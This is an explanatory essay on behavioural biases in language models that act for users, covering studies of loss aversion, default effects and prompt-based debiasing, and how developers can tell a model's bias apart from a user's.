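A language model that interviews users or answers for them may add its own biases. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. The newer and larger models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but they answered questions about beliefs correctly more often. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

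Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain part of the first pattern. This is plausible because a model trained on people's comparisons would pick up any tastes and biases the raters shared. But they offer it as a conjecture, and their study used only six questions and models from 2023 and 2024.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested loss aversion by having GPT-4o accept or refuse coin tosses that could win 6 dollars or lose between 2 and 9. Without an abstract to read, the model behaved as if its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, were 1.09. After it received the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which puts the human average at 1.96, its λ rose to 1.79. With the abstract of a paper that found almost no loss aversion, its λ was 1.04. Qwen2.5-72B, the second model they tested, moved in the same direction but much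 less, with a λ of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

These figures are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer using only the information provided. Another of their experiments left out that instruction and described how people had supposedly chosen in an earlier study. Both models still moved towards the behaviour described, and it made almost no difference whether the description mentioned 43 people or 10,583. An assistant that looks up research on loss aversion before it acts for a user might therefore become more loss averse, regardless of how loss averse the user is.

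Default effects are less clear. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read about 32 everyday decisions and estimated how likely one option was to be better for the person in the story. In some versions, one option was the current state or a pre-filled default, and the models were told that chance had decided which option it was. None of the planned tests confirmed that either one affected the estimates, while advice from an informed adviser moved them by more than 5 percentage points.

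Jhang warns that this doesn't prove there is no effect, and notes that models preferred change in one earlier study and the status quo in another. The new test also removed the usual reasons to favour a default, since its stories explained that switching was free and that the default was not advice. Real forms rarely include such an explanation. The models were also judging what would be best for somebody else, and they might choose differently when acting as agents.

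Prompting only partly removes such biases. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. This made the answers only modestly more rational, and adding useful information to the instruction didn't help. Yechiam and Tarabeih had more success when GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The reported human behaviour then changed the model's choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people didn't lower its expected payoff.

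A prompt that helps one model can harm another. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. In one test, the text had already revealed what happened, so the right probability was 100 per cent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by about 10 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4 points. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the model they will use, and test it again when they replace that model.

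Removing a model's bias is also a different task from correcting a user's. If Kate's assistant follows the rational-investor prompt, it will try for a table at the new restaurant, although she would have booked the other one. The prompt makes the assistant less biased but worse at choosing as Kate would. Nate has the opposite problem if his assistant behaves as if λ were 1.79, because it will book the mediocre restaurant for him.

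Developers can separate the model's bias from the user's by testing each on its own. To test the model, they can keep the user's answers fixed, change only which option the prompt describes as current, and compare the recommendations. They should also repeat each prompt unchanged, since a model's answers vary from run to run. To test the user, they can give her the same choice in both frames without involving the model, using wording that a person has checked.
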